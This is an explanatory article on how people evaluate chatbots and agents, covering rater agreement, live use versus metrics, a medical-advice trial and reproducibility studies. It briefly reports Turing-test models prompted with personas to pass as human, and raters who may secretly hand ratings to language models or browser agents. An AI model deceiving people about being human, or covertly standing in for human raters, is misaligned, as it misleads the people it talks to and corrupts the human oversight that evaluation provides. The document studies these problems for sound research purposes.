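# Human evaluation of interactive language systems

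## How people evaluate a system they can talk to

An interactive language system is a program that converses with a person, or carries out a person's instructions, over several turns, such as a chatbot, a customer-service agent or a character in a game world. In human evaluation, people judge the quality of such a system by using it or by reading what it wrote, and the evaluator turns their answers into numbers. Fully automatic scoring is difficult because almost any message has a vast number of acceptable replies. Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) point out in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* that a program comparing each reply with a pre-written answer will mark many good replies as wrong.

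What counts as quality depends on what the system is for. An open-chat system holds conversations with no set goal, as when someone tells a companion app about their day. A task-oriented system exists to get something done, such as the agent in a shop's help window that arranges a return. Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019) note in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* that designers of chat systems usually want long conversations, while the ideal task-oriented dialogue satisfies the user in as few exchanges as possible. A grounded agent is an interactive system whose words refer to a shared environment and whose actions change it, such as a helper in a building game that puts a red block on the tower when a player asks. A modern assistant can fill all three roles, so the evaluator has to decide which one to test.

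### Four choices behind every evaluation

Anyone who sets up a human evaluation has to decide who takes part, what they do, who judges, and what form the judgement takes.

The participant is the person who talks to or works with the system. Deriu and colleagues describe laboratory studies, including one in which 36 people solved set tasks by voice with a supervisor in the room. They also describe field studies, including one in Pittsburgh that routed evening calls about bus times to the competing systems and asked the callers for feedback. Most recent work relies on crowdworkers, who take individual paid tasks through an online platform. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) also include trained experts, and observe that both experts and crowdworkers may not resemble the people who will eventually use the system.

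Instructions shape the conversation that the judges will later score. Smith and colleagues had each crowdworker play a character described in two sentences, open with "Hi!" and stop after six turns on each side. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, set no topic and asked undergraduates for at least 30 turns per conversation. Ji's participants picked their own subject and sent at least ten messages. A short chat cannot show whether a system forgets what it was told an hour ago, and a participant instructed to provoke the system will produce a very different transcript from one instructed to be friendly. For a task-oriented system, participants normally get a scenario with a goal and the facts they need to reach it.

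The rater may be the participant or an outsider. In live evaluation, a person interacts with the system in real time. In static evaluation, the system adds a single reply to a pre-written conversation, and raters judge that reply. A method between these two has outside raters read complete conversations that other people held with the system. In *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, Finch and Choi (2020) reviewed 20 papers on open chat published since 2018. Sixteen used static evaluation, and only two had people talk to the system and then rate it. Some evaluators now replace the participant with a simulated user (a language model playing the customer) or the rater with a language-model judge.

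That leaves the form of the judgement, which is easiest to explain on a single case.

### One return, scored five ways

Suppose a customer called Ana wants to return a kettle. She opens the shop's help window and asks to return an order. The agent asks for the order number. Ana gives it and adds that the lid arrived cracked. The agent confirms the order and asks why she is returning it, so she has to explain again. The agent apologises for the damage, tells her that £40 will reach her card within five working days, and emails her a postage label. Ana thanks the agent, and in its fourth turn it wishes her a good day. In the shop's records, the return is open and the label has been sent, but the refund is listed as store credit and there is no card payment.

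In a participant survey, Ana herself rates the chat as soon as it ends. She might give 4 out of 5 for satisfaction, since she believes the money is on its way, and 3 for how well the agent understood her. Surveys differ in length and scale. Ji and colleagues asked participants to rate seven statements, including "The conversation with the chatbot was interesting", on a line from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 100 ("strongly agree"), with no words in between.

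An outside rater, who has only the transcript, can give a Likert rating, which is a score on a short numbered scale such as 1 to 5. Raters usually give one score per quality. Finch and Choi propose eight qualities: grammaticality, relevance, informativeness, emotional understanding, engagingness, consistency, proactivity (moving the conversation to new topics at suitable moments) and overall quality. They merged 21 differently named qualities from the papers they surveyed to get these eight. One of those papers had used "consistency" for whether a reply was fluent and grammatical. The rater might give Ana's whole conversation a 4 for overall quality, or might score each turn separately, say 5, 2, 5 and 4. The mean of the turn scores is also 4, but they show that the problem was in the second turn.

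In a pairwise comparison, the rater reads Ana's conversation alongside one in which another customer returned a toaster through a rival agent, and picks the better one. Smith and colleagues asked raters "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", but a shop would more likely ask which agent handled the return better. Finch and colleagues also let raters answer "neither" when they could not tell the two apart. Each comparison is a win, a loss or a tie, so the system's score is its win rate, such as 65% for 26 wins in 40 comparisons. Raters can also compare systems during a live conversation. In one procedure Smith and colleagues tested, the participant saw a reply from each of two models after every message, and the conversation continued from the one they chose.

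A behaviour label is a yes-or-no mark for whether a given turn shows a defined fault or quality. Finch and colleagues defined 16 of them, including "ignore" (the response ignores what the user just said), "self contradiction" and "empathetic". The agent's second turn in Ana's conversation is marked "ignore", so the rate of that fault in her conversation is one turn in four, or 25%. The third turn is marked "empathetic" because it includes an apology. The system's overall rate for a label is the proportion of turns marked with it across all conversations. Raters need some training to apply such labels. Finch's raters practised on three prepared conversations, saw their mistakes explained, and could start paid work on a set of labels only if they made few errors on the last conversation.

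Task success can be measured without asking for anyone's opinion. A human or automatic checker compares the shop's records with what Ana asked for and what the agent promised her. The return is open and the label has been sent, but the refund went to the wrong place. If success requires all three to be right, the conversation fails and lowers the system's task-success rate, the share of conversations that pass. This works because the evaluator can write down a task-oriented system's goal in advance. It also works for a grounded agent when the instruction has a definite result, such as the red block being on the tower, but not for open chat, which has no comparable result to check.

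### Reliability, validity and sensitivity

Ana's 4 is a fair record of how she felt but a bad guide to whether the money will reach her card. A measure is valid to the extent that it captures what the evaluator wants to measure, so the same score can be a valid measure of satisfaction without being a valid measure of task success.

Reliability is the extent to which repeated measurements give the same result. If three more people read Ana's transcript and gave it 2, 3 and 5, we could learn little from the single 4. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, treat reliability as a precondition for showing validity, because when raters contradict one another, either some of them are wrong or the rating scheme does not suit the material. Reliability does not guarantee validity, because raters can share a prejudice and agree on something false. James (2026),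 in *Counting on Consensus*, adds that oversimplified guidelines can produce high agreement, and that low agreement sometimes reflects real ambiguity in the text rather than carelessness.

A method's sensitivity is the smallest difference between systems it can detect with a given amount of data. Finch and colleagues calculated that 100 conversations per chatbot gave them an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.4 points between two chatbots, assuming that ratings on their five-point scale had a standard deviation of one point. The amount of data needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so detecting a gap of 0.2 points would take about 400 conversations per chatbot. Researchers also measure sensitivity directly. Finch and colleagues counted how many of the six possible pairs of their four chatbots each measure could separate by a statistically significant margin, meaning one larger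 than chance would readily produce. Smith and colleagues estimated how many hours of crowdwork were needed for a difference to become significant.

### Agreement between raters

Researchers usually measure reliability by having several people rate the same material and checking how often they agree. Raw agreement percentages are misleading because raters who answer at random will sometimes agree. Artstein and Poesio give the example of a label that applies to 95% of items. Two people who assign it at random at that rate will agree about 90% of the time.

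The coefficient known as Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by setting the disagreement between raters against the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two raters mark 100 turns for "ignore" and differ on 20 of them. Observed disagreement is 0.2. If each rater says yes about half the time, they would differ on about half the turns by chance, so expected disagreement is 0.5. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the raters disagree more than they would by chance.

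In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) gives an example in which two observers mark ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six. Because 14 of their 20 marks are zeros, chance alone would have them differ on only about 44% of the items. They differ on 40%, which is barely better than chance, so alpha is only 0.095. For numbered scales, the same formula weights each disagreement by its size. With squared differences, a 4 against a 5 counts as 1, and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16.

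The acceptable level of alpha is a matter of convention. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, cite 0.67 as the standard minimum for tentative conclusions, but do not apply it to subjective ratings. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), three annotators judged whole conversations of about 20 utterances, and alpha stayed below 0.25 for every label. The researchers suspected that this was partly because the annotators had attended to different utterances. Agreement also depends on what is being rated. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) tested six systems on long written answers, and several of the systems were close in quality. Agreement rose substantially when the researchers kept only three clearly different ones. Alpha values from different studies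 are therefore hard to compare.

### Comparing two orderings of systems

Evaluators often care more about how systems rank than about their exact scores. Rank correlation measures how closely two rankings match. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly reversed ones, with values near 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

Suppose participants rank four systems A, B, C, D, and outside raters rank them A, C, B, D. Kendall's tau, one of the two common measures of rank correlation, compares the order of every pair. The two groups agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one (B and C), so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Spearman's rho, the other measure, uses how many places each system moves between the two rankings. B and C each move one place, so the squared distances add up to 2, and the formula for four systems, 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15), gives 0.8. With so few systems, one swap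 changes either figure a lot.

Neither measure depends on the level of the scores. If outside raters mark every agent a full point lower than participants do, the order is unchanged and the rank correlation is still 1. Pearson's correlation, which many studies report instead, measures how closely the scores themselves follow a straight line, but a constant offset doesn't change it either. James therefore treats correlations as signs of association and warns against reading them as agreement.

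### Why averages can be steady when single ratings are not

A rating of one conversation depends on the system but also on much else, such as the rater's severity, the topic, and whether the exchange happened to go well. When these other influences are random, they largely cancel in an average over many conversations. The random error in an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent ratings.

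Suppose two agents have true average scores of 4.0 and 3.6, and single ratings of each vary by a standard deviation of one point. If scores are treated as continuous, a random rating of the worse agent will be higher than a random rating of the better one about 39% of the time. When each agent's score is the average of 100 ratings, the worse agent comes out ahead roughly once in 400 tries, even though the individual ratings are just as noisy.

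Ji and colleagues found this pattern in practice. They ran the same live evaluation of ten chatbots twice on a crowdwork platform. Among raters who passed the quality checks, the scores of any two raters most often correlated at between 0.6 and 0.7. The chatbots' overall average scores correlated at 0.969 (Pearson) across the two runs. The first run's averages were based on 1,075 conversations. Before averaging, the researchers rescaled each rater's scores by that rater's mean and spread to remove differences in severity.

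Averaging several raters' scores for one conversation also helps, but it steadies only that conversation's score. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that researchers who use averaged ratings should report the reliability of the average, since the figure for a single rater understates it. Müller and colleagues calculated both figures for crowdworkers who read film-recommendation dialogues between two people. For satisfaction, differences between the dialogues accounted for 30% of the variation in single ratings, a reliability of 0.30. Averaging about five raters divides the other 70% by five and raises reliability to 0.69. For how human the recommender seemed, reliability rose from 0.12 to only 0.41, because the raters agreed less to begin with.

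Averaging ratings cannot recover a shared view of a quality if the raters don't have one. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) gives an example from outside dialogue, in which annotators counted errors in texts that systems had written from structured data. Agreement between annotators (alpha) was 0.578 for single texts and 0.902 for system totals, but for "misleading" errors it was 0.033 for single texts and −0.072 for system totals.

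Collecting more ratings does not cancel errors that raters have in common. If every rater likes long replies, a thousand ratings will produce a very steady score that partly measures length. The pool of raters can also shift as a whole. Smith and colleagues found that their single-system scores depended heavily on the day they collected them, so they ran all four of their chatbots at the same time.

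## The case for live use by people as the standard

Researchers still treat live use by people as the standard for interactive systems, even though raters are noisy and rater pools shift. In its strongest form, the view is that a system built for people is good if it works when people use it, so any other measure is a prediction of that result and has to be checked. This view does not depend on individual ratings being accurate. Smith and colleagues compared five ways of collecting human ratings and found that each did poorly in some setting, yet they still wrote that automatic metrics "are no replacement for having human raters judge" a conversation. Doctors make a similar point. In *AI medical chatbots*, Salisbury (2026) likens a chatbot's exam results to the effects of a drug "in vitro", in a test tube, which may not carry over to "in vivo", in a patient.

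Four arguments support the view, though some of them support only part of it.

### There is no answer key

Someone who hears "Why don't we go see a movie?" can accept, refuse, ask what is on or change the subject. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) used this example to show what happens when an evaluator treats one possible reply as the right one. In the reference conversation, the person refused and proposed "something active". A system that answered "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" would score 0, because the two replies have no words in common.

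Dialogue researchers of the time had borrowed such word-overlap metrics from machine translation and summarisation. BLEU, the best known, measures what share of a reply's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference reply. If the reference is "thanks for the help" and the system writes "thanks for the info", three of the reply's four words match, as do two of its three word pairs. BLEU-2, which uses single words and pairs, is the geometric mean of 3/4 and 2/3, or about 0.71. The reply "much appreciated" would score 0 despite its similar meaning, because it shares no words with the reference.

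Liu and colleagues compared these metrics with ratings from 25 volunteers in their computer science department. The volunteers rated replies on a scale of 1 to 5 for 20 Twitter conversations and 20 technical-help chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation came with five candidate replies: three from different systems, one written by a person and one drawn at random from elsewhere in the data. The researchers dropped two volunteers whose ratings agreed too little with the others.

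On the Twitter conversations, BLEU-2 correlated best with the human ratings, at 0.36 (Spearman), and ROUGE, a summarisation metric, correlated worst, at 0.12. On the Ubuntu chats, the researchers could not distinguish any metric's correlation from zero. When they split the volunteers at random into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95 on both sets of conversations. The candidate responses ranged from apt to irrelevant, which should have made them easier to score automatically.

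Metrics that compare meanings did no better. These "embedding" metrics represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. In one Twitter exchange, a person wrote that they had never felt sadder, and the embedding metrics gave a high score to the reply "i'm just so happy for you". The scores also differed between systems by statistically significant amounts on both sets of conversations. A researcher who looked only at those scores would have concluded that some systems were better than others on the Ubuntu chats, even though the scores there had no detectable relation to what people thought of the replies.

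Simple text statistics still match human opinion poorly. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) compared several of them with lay people's ratings of AI tools that advise patients on how urgently they need care. The strongest correlation had an absolute value of 0.35, for a measure of fluency based on how predictable the text is. A standard readability formula had almost no correlation with rated clarity (−0.06). None of these statistics requires a reference reply, so the lack of one cannot fully explain the poor match.

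Liu's volunteers read single replies to fixed conversations, so the study is evidence for human judgement rather than for live use. The argument is also weaker for narrower tasks. Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to do better where a system only has to put a set message into words, and in Ana's case the shop's records come close to an answer key. For open conversation, they suggested that learning to score replies might be as hard as learning to write them, in which case "we must concede and always use human evaluations". Language models now write good replies, so this reason for using human evaluators is much weaker.

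### What a single reply leaves out

Smith and colleagues argue that an evaluation has to cover many turns to catch repetition and contradiction. In static evaluation, someone else wrote the earlier turns, so the system has nothing of its own to repeat or contradict. Adding up scores for separate turns also may not match a person's judgment of the whole conversation. Smith and colleagues cite psychological research in which people gave extra weight to what came first and last.

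This argument supports evaluating whole conversations, but a person need not take part in every one. Two copies of a model can talk to each other, and an outside reader can spot contradictions in the transcript. Smith and colleagues accept that these "self-chats" have been useful in experiments, but they advise some scepticism because no human guides the conversation to test how the system interacts.

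A stronger reason to put a person in the conversation is that the person and the system adapt to each other, which a fixed script doesn't allow. Ana's replies depend on what the agent asks, and its next question depends on her reply. People also learn how to handle a particular system. Smith and colleagues point to earlier work in which crowdworkers got better at using a bot over time, though there is little direct evidence of this.

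The omission is large in medicine. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a "preformulation gap" between benchmarks, which give the model a complete, orderly case, and patients, who may not know which of their symptoms matter. Doctors close the gap by taking a history. In a classic outpatient study that the paper cites, a doctor's diagnosis based on the referral letter and the history matched the one finally accepted for 66 of 80 new patients. A test that supplies the history therefore leaves out much of the work of diagnosis.

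The remaining argument is about what quality means. If the people who use a companion app find it dull, no other fact could show that it is interesting. Smith and colleagues see advantages in releasing a system to people who "genuinely want to talk to it" and recording how long they stay and whether they return. But they add that other groups can't easily repeat such a study and that the users may want things that have little to do with the research.

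For a system that gives advice, what users make of it includes what they do with the advice.

### A randomised trial of medical advice

The best evidence for live use comes from Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, in groups that resembled the national population, and gave each person up to two of ten medical scenarios to treat as their own. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the relevant conditions.

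The researchers randomly assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, often the National Health Service's. The researchers collected 600 responses from each of the four groups. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and separately had GPT-4o play the patient and consult each of the three models.

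| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group, who had no model, as among people with one. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care. Bean and colleagues write in a plain-language summary that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement, which fits the result for conditions but overstates the result for the level of care.

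In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with more than 90% when they had the full scenario. Participants then left many of these correct suggestions out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and participants' choices among them were correct only slightly more often.

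Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and further symptoms came up later in only seven of those 16. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could reply. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

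Neither exam questions nor simulated patients would have predicted these results. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, chosen to match the scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its human users answered that scenario correctly. Simulated patients succeeded too often, and their results varied too little. In 26 of the 30 pairings of a model with a scenario, they chose the right level of care either every time or never. They also did not show which scenarios people would find hard. The line relating simulated to human accuracy would have had a slope of 1 if the two had risen together point for point. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the level of care. For naming conditions they were zero or slightly negative, with wide margins of error.

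Bean and colleagues collected the trial's data in late 2024, with models that are now well out of date, and they say it is unclear whether gains on medical benchmarks since then will reach real users. The participants were also role-playing. Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Symptom checkers* that written cases are not sufficient for judging such tools, and that researchers should recruit people in advance and follow them through real episodes of illness, which would involve more live use than the trial did.

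Different users can produce the opposite result. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 medical students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. The students had medical training and worked on different cases, so the two trials do not contradict each other. Together they suggest that a model's accuracy with users depends heavily on who the users are, and testing the model alone cannot show this.

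### Is the standard only a convention?

One could object that this argument is circular. Liu and colleagues took a low correlation with human ratings as proof that the metrics were bad. DeepMind did something similar when it checked substitute measures of its agents in a 3D world against live interaction with people. If researchers validate every substitute against human judgement, and blame the substitute whenever the two disagree, no result could count against the human judges, and their authority would rest on an agreement among researchers.

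The ratings from Liu's two groups of volunteers correlated at 0.95. That would be very unlikely if each person had rated on a whim, though a shared bias could also have produced this correlation.

The medical trial gives a better reply, because its measure did not depend on whether participants liked the chatbot. Bean and colleagues compared participants' decisions with those doctors had made beforehand. Trials of AI tutors take a similar approach when they measure what students learn. The doctors' answers are also human judgements, but the doctors were not judging the conversation, and later events could in principle prove them wrong. Live use can therefore be checked against something other than users' opinions wherever the system's job has a verifiable result. Open chat has no such result, so the objection still largely applies there, because "interesting" means what the chosen raters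 find interesting, and the choice of raters is partly a convention.

### When judges reward imitation

The oldest live evaluation is the Turing test, proposed by Alan Turing in 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person. It also shows that people can judge the wrong quality in a live evaluation. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first released in 2025, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the test with 126 undergraduates and 158 online participants. An interrogator exchanged text messages on a split screen with two "witnesses" at once, a person and a program, and after at most five minutes had to say which was the person. A program's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the person, so guessing would produce a rate of 50%.

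Some of the language models received only a basic instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, plus background on the game and recent news. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention.

| Program | Win rate with persona | Win rate without persona |
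|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA | not applicable | 23% |

With the persona, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human far more often than they chose the real person. Longer conversations did not prevent this. In a repeat with 15-minute conversations, GPT-5, which replaced the withdrawn GPT-4.5, won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a smaller test in Finnish, a language and culture that the researchers had expected to be difficult for the model. The judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times.

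The persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without adding anything to what the model could work out or do for a user. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style, such as a typo. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude to be an AI. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a UC San Diego news article about the study, Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models". In their paper, Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, and that this idea will change as people get used to machines.

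A defender of live use can reply that Jones and Bergen asked interrogators which witness was human, so choosing a program that imitates people well was a reasonable mistake. Bean's participants had to decide whether to call an ambulance, and a chatty persona would not have made a wrong decision correct.

The reply works only if evaluators choose their questions with the same care, but they often ask about humanness directly. Smith and colleagues asked their raters three questions, including "Which speaker sounds more human?" A developer who tunes a system to win that comparison may end up with one that uses more slang and makes more typos. Broader questions about preference could reward the same surface features, although Jones and Bergen did not test this. Ana's shop could avoid the problem by asking her whether the agent had sorted out her return, provided the shop also checked where the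 £40 went.

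## The case that human ratings need repair first

Asking people whether the agent sorted out Ana's return is useful to other researchers only if they know the question's exact wording, how many people answered it and who they were. Published evaluations often leave these details out. Some researchers therefore accept human judgement as the standard but hold that current human evaluations are too inconsistent to provide it. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) points out that without knowing how well human evaluations reproduce, researchers can't know how reliable those evaluations are, or how far to trust the automatic measures they check against them.

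More work now depends on those checks. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract details from 3,334 conference papers on text generation, about a quarter of them on dialogue. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of papers with a human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. The share with a language-model judge rose from below 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Of the 679 papers that used such a judge, 254 compared it with human ratings, so any fault in those ratings weakens the case for the judge.

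### One word, fifteen meanings

Finch and Choi found 21 names for qualities in papers on open chat, and 11 of them appeared in only one paper. Even a shared name did not make scores comparable. Nine papers rated fluency, on scales of 0 to 2, 0 to 3, 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, so a 2 was the top mark in some papers and close to the bottom in another. Papers also defined the same quality differently. One defined an informative reply as one that added something new to what the user had said, and another as one that had "unique words and multi-topic clauses".

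Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, found the same disorder on a larger scale. They read 165 papers with human evaluations, published between 2000 and 2019 at two conference series on text generation. They counted each quality evaluated in each paper as a separate evaluation, which gave 478. The papers used 204 names for what Howcroft and colleagues judged to be 71 distinct qualities. They did not define the quality in 279 of the 478 evaluations, and did not give the wording of the question in 311. They used "fluency" for 15 different qualities or combinations of qualities, including grammaticality, readability and resemblance to human writing.

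In 50 cases, one question covered several qualities at once. If Ana's shop asked how "clear and helpful" its agent was, two raters who both found it clear but unhelpful could reasonably choose different scores.

The figure of 71 is uncertain. When Howcroft and colleagues tested their labelling scheme on ten other papers, nine annotators working alone agreed only slightly on which quality each paper had measured (alpha 0.12). The five who agreed most reached 0.25. The researchers blamed the low agreement partly on the papers' lack of detail, and revised their guidelines before the final count. The counts of missing definitions and questions are more certain, because an annotator only has to check whether the paper includes them.

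### Trying to repeat published studies

Poor reporting does not prove that the ratings were bad. To find out, someone has to rerun the studies. ReproHum, a project led by Anya Belz with partner laboratories in several countries, aims to do this. The team began with papers published between 2018 and 2022 at a leading language-processing conference and in its associated journal. They dropped papers without a new human evaluation, and those whose evaluations needed highly specialised raters, ran over a long period or would cost more than about $2,000 to repeat.

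| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Matched the search terms | 177 |
| Had a suitable, affordable human evaluation | 116 |
| Author replied to emails | 45 |
| Author supplied enough information to continue | 20 |
| Had at least one fully documented experiment | 15 |

Without the authors' help, the team could have repeated fewer than 5% of the 116. The number of participants was unclear in 59 papers, and in 37 the team could not tell what kind of people had taken part. Authors who replied but could not help had most often left the position they held at the time, usually as graduate students, and had not kept the files.

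The 15 remaining papers contained 20 fully documented experiments. The team chose six to repeat and found flaws in five. A companion paper, *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023), lists reporting mistakes, errors in scripts and improvised manual interference during experiments. Six is a small sample, but these researchers had kept their files and answered emails, so they are unlikely to be the most careless in the field. The team gave up its original plan. It now standardises a study, corrects it where necessary, runs the new version twice and compares the two runs with each other.

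The companion paper also collects results from six earlier reproductions. Belz and colleagues measured how far repeated scores fell from the originals with a coefficient of variation, the spread of the scores as a percentage of their average. The coefficient was about 6 when raters only had to identify which of two stances a text took. For the other judgements, such as clarity, grammatical correctness and strength of preference, it ranged from 9 to 72.

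Rankings also reproduced poorly. None of the five reproductions that allowed a comparison confirmed the original order of systems on every quality. Of 13 separate rankings, three matched the original and three were exactly reversed. The reversals are less serious than they look, because a study of two systems can only confirm the order or reverse it. Two of them also came from a reproduction that used five raters and a ten-point scale instead of the original three raters and five-point scale.

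Later attempts within ReproHum have had mixed results. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, had people rank three fact-check explanations by coverage for each of 40 inputs, and their results supported the original conclusions. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) reports repeating an experiment on a tool that detects missing or superfluous content in translations. The repeat supported the main claims, but some results differed even though the researchers used the same data, interface and guidelines. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, in *ReproHum #0927-03*, could not reproduce fluency judgements from an earlier study. They had little information about that study and no access to its pool of participants, so this does not show which of the two results is wrong.

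*Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* (Thomson, Reiter and colleagues, 2025) explains that identical experiments can disagree because they sample different raters or items, or because one of them was run badly. A single repeat usually cannot show which is the cause. Systematic reviews that pool many comparable studies would help, but the paper says these "barely exist" in the field.

Most of this evidence comes from people reading short texts. Only one of ReproHum's 20 fully documented experiments concerned dialogue. Live evaluations are probably harder to repeat, because a second group of participants will hold different conversations as well as give different scores.

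### The live evaluation that ConvAI2 threw away

ConvAI2, a 2018 competition, shows how a live evaluation can fail even when its organisers record everything. Its 23 entrants built chatbots to get to know a stranger by talking about things like pets and hobbies. The organisers planned to have both paid crowdworkers and volunteers judge the best entries, with the volunteers reaching the bots through Facebook Messenger and Telegram. In *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019) considered the volunteer evaluation closer to real use than the paid task, but the organisers discarded all of the volunteers' results.

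Many of the volunteers' conversations were senseless, offensive or contrary to the instructions, and the organisers had no systematic way to separate them from the good ones. In one conversation, the volunteer repeatedly typed "Bye" and little else, and the bot received 5 out of 5, while a sensible conversation about dogs and hockey received a 4. Although payment is only part of what motivates people, Dinan and colleagues had expected unpaid volunteers to follow instructions less closely than crowdworkers.

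Random scores that affected all the bots equally would largely have averaged out over enough conversations. But a bot that attracted more pranksters than its rivals could have moved up or down the rankings because of them, and the organisers could not rule this out.

Automatic scores could not safely replace human ratings. The organisers found that a bot that answered every message with "i am you to do and your is like" would have scored 19.6 on F1, a measure of word overlap with a human reply, while the best entry scored 19.5.

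The crowdworkers therefore decided the grand prize. Each of the six finalists had 100 short conversations with crowdworkers, who rated how enjoyable each one was on a scale of 1 to 4. The team Lost in Conversation won with an average of 3.11. Hugging Face, which had led on all three automatic measures, came second with 2.68. To understand the upset, Dinan and colleagues had two annotators score a random sample of both bots' conversations without knowing which bot was which. Both annotators gave lower scores than the crowdworkers but also preferred Lost in Conversation. Their comments suggested that the Hugging Face bot lost because it asked too many questions. It opened a reply with a question word 107 times in its 100 conversations, compared with 12 times for humans.

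The paid ratings thus passed a reasonable check, but the data closest to real use went to waste. The organisers might have saved some of it by fixing an exclusion rule in advance, such as dropping any conversation in which the volunteer mostly repeated one message. Choosing the rule after seeing the scores would have been risky because different rules could have favoured different teams.

### Raters who may not be people

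Paid raters may use a language model to do much of their work, since crowdworkers who are paid by the task earn more if they finish faster. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in the early study *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise abstracts. Using keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

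That range comes from one platform in 2023 and a task especially well suited to language models. Veselovsky and colleagues say it is unclear whether the range applies to other tasks. It is also not an estimate of how many raters use language models today, when the models are far more capable.

A worker in a live evaluation can paste the chatbot's messages into another model and send back its answers, so the transcript records a conversation between two programs. The worker can also use a model to choose the score, which is harder to detect because a score leaves no prose for a classifier to examine. An automated agent that can operate a web browser could do the whole job, from accepting the task to submitting the rating, without a person reading any of it.

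The usual safeguards offer limited protection against raters who use language models. Attention checks catch people who skip the instructions, but a capable model can read the instructions and pass. Researchers can't count on recognizing a model from its messages either, since interrogators in Jones and Bergen's Turing test usually judged GPT-4.5 to be the human when it was given a persona. High agreement could even be a sign of the problem, because if five raters copy their scores from the same model, alpha will be high. A language-model judge that matched those scores would appear to agree with human raters.

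Veselovsky and colleagues called on platforms, researchers and workers to find new ways to ensure that human data comes from humans, and offered their detection method as a starting point. Keystroke records are more informative for long typed answers than for scores. A supervised laboratory session removes most of the doubt about who is answering, but limits how many people, and which people, can take part.

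### What careful designs achieve, and what critics still ask for

Defenders of human evaluation can reply that these are faults of execution. Ji and colleagues ran their live evaluation of ten chatbots twice and got almost the same averages. The ConvAI2 annotators confirmed the crowdworkers' choice, and Loakman and Lin's repeat supported the original study. Human judgement can therefore give repeatable results. Critics do not deny this, but they object that readers usually cannot tell whether a particular published evaluation is reliable. Ji's two runs also came from one team, so they are weaker evidence than a repeat by another laboratory.

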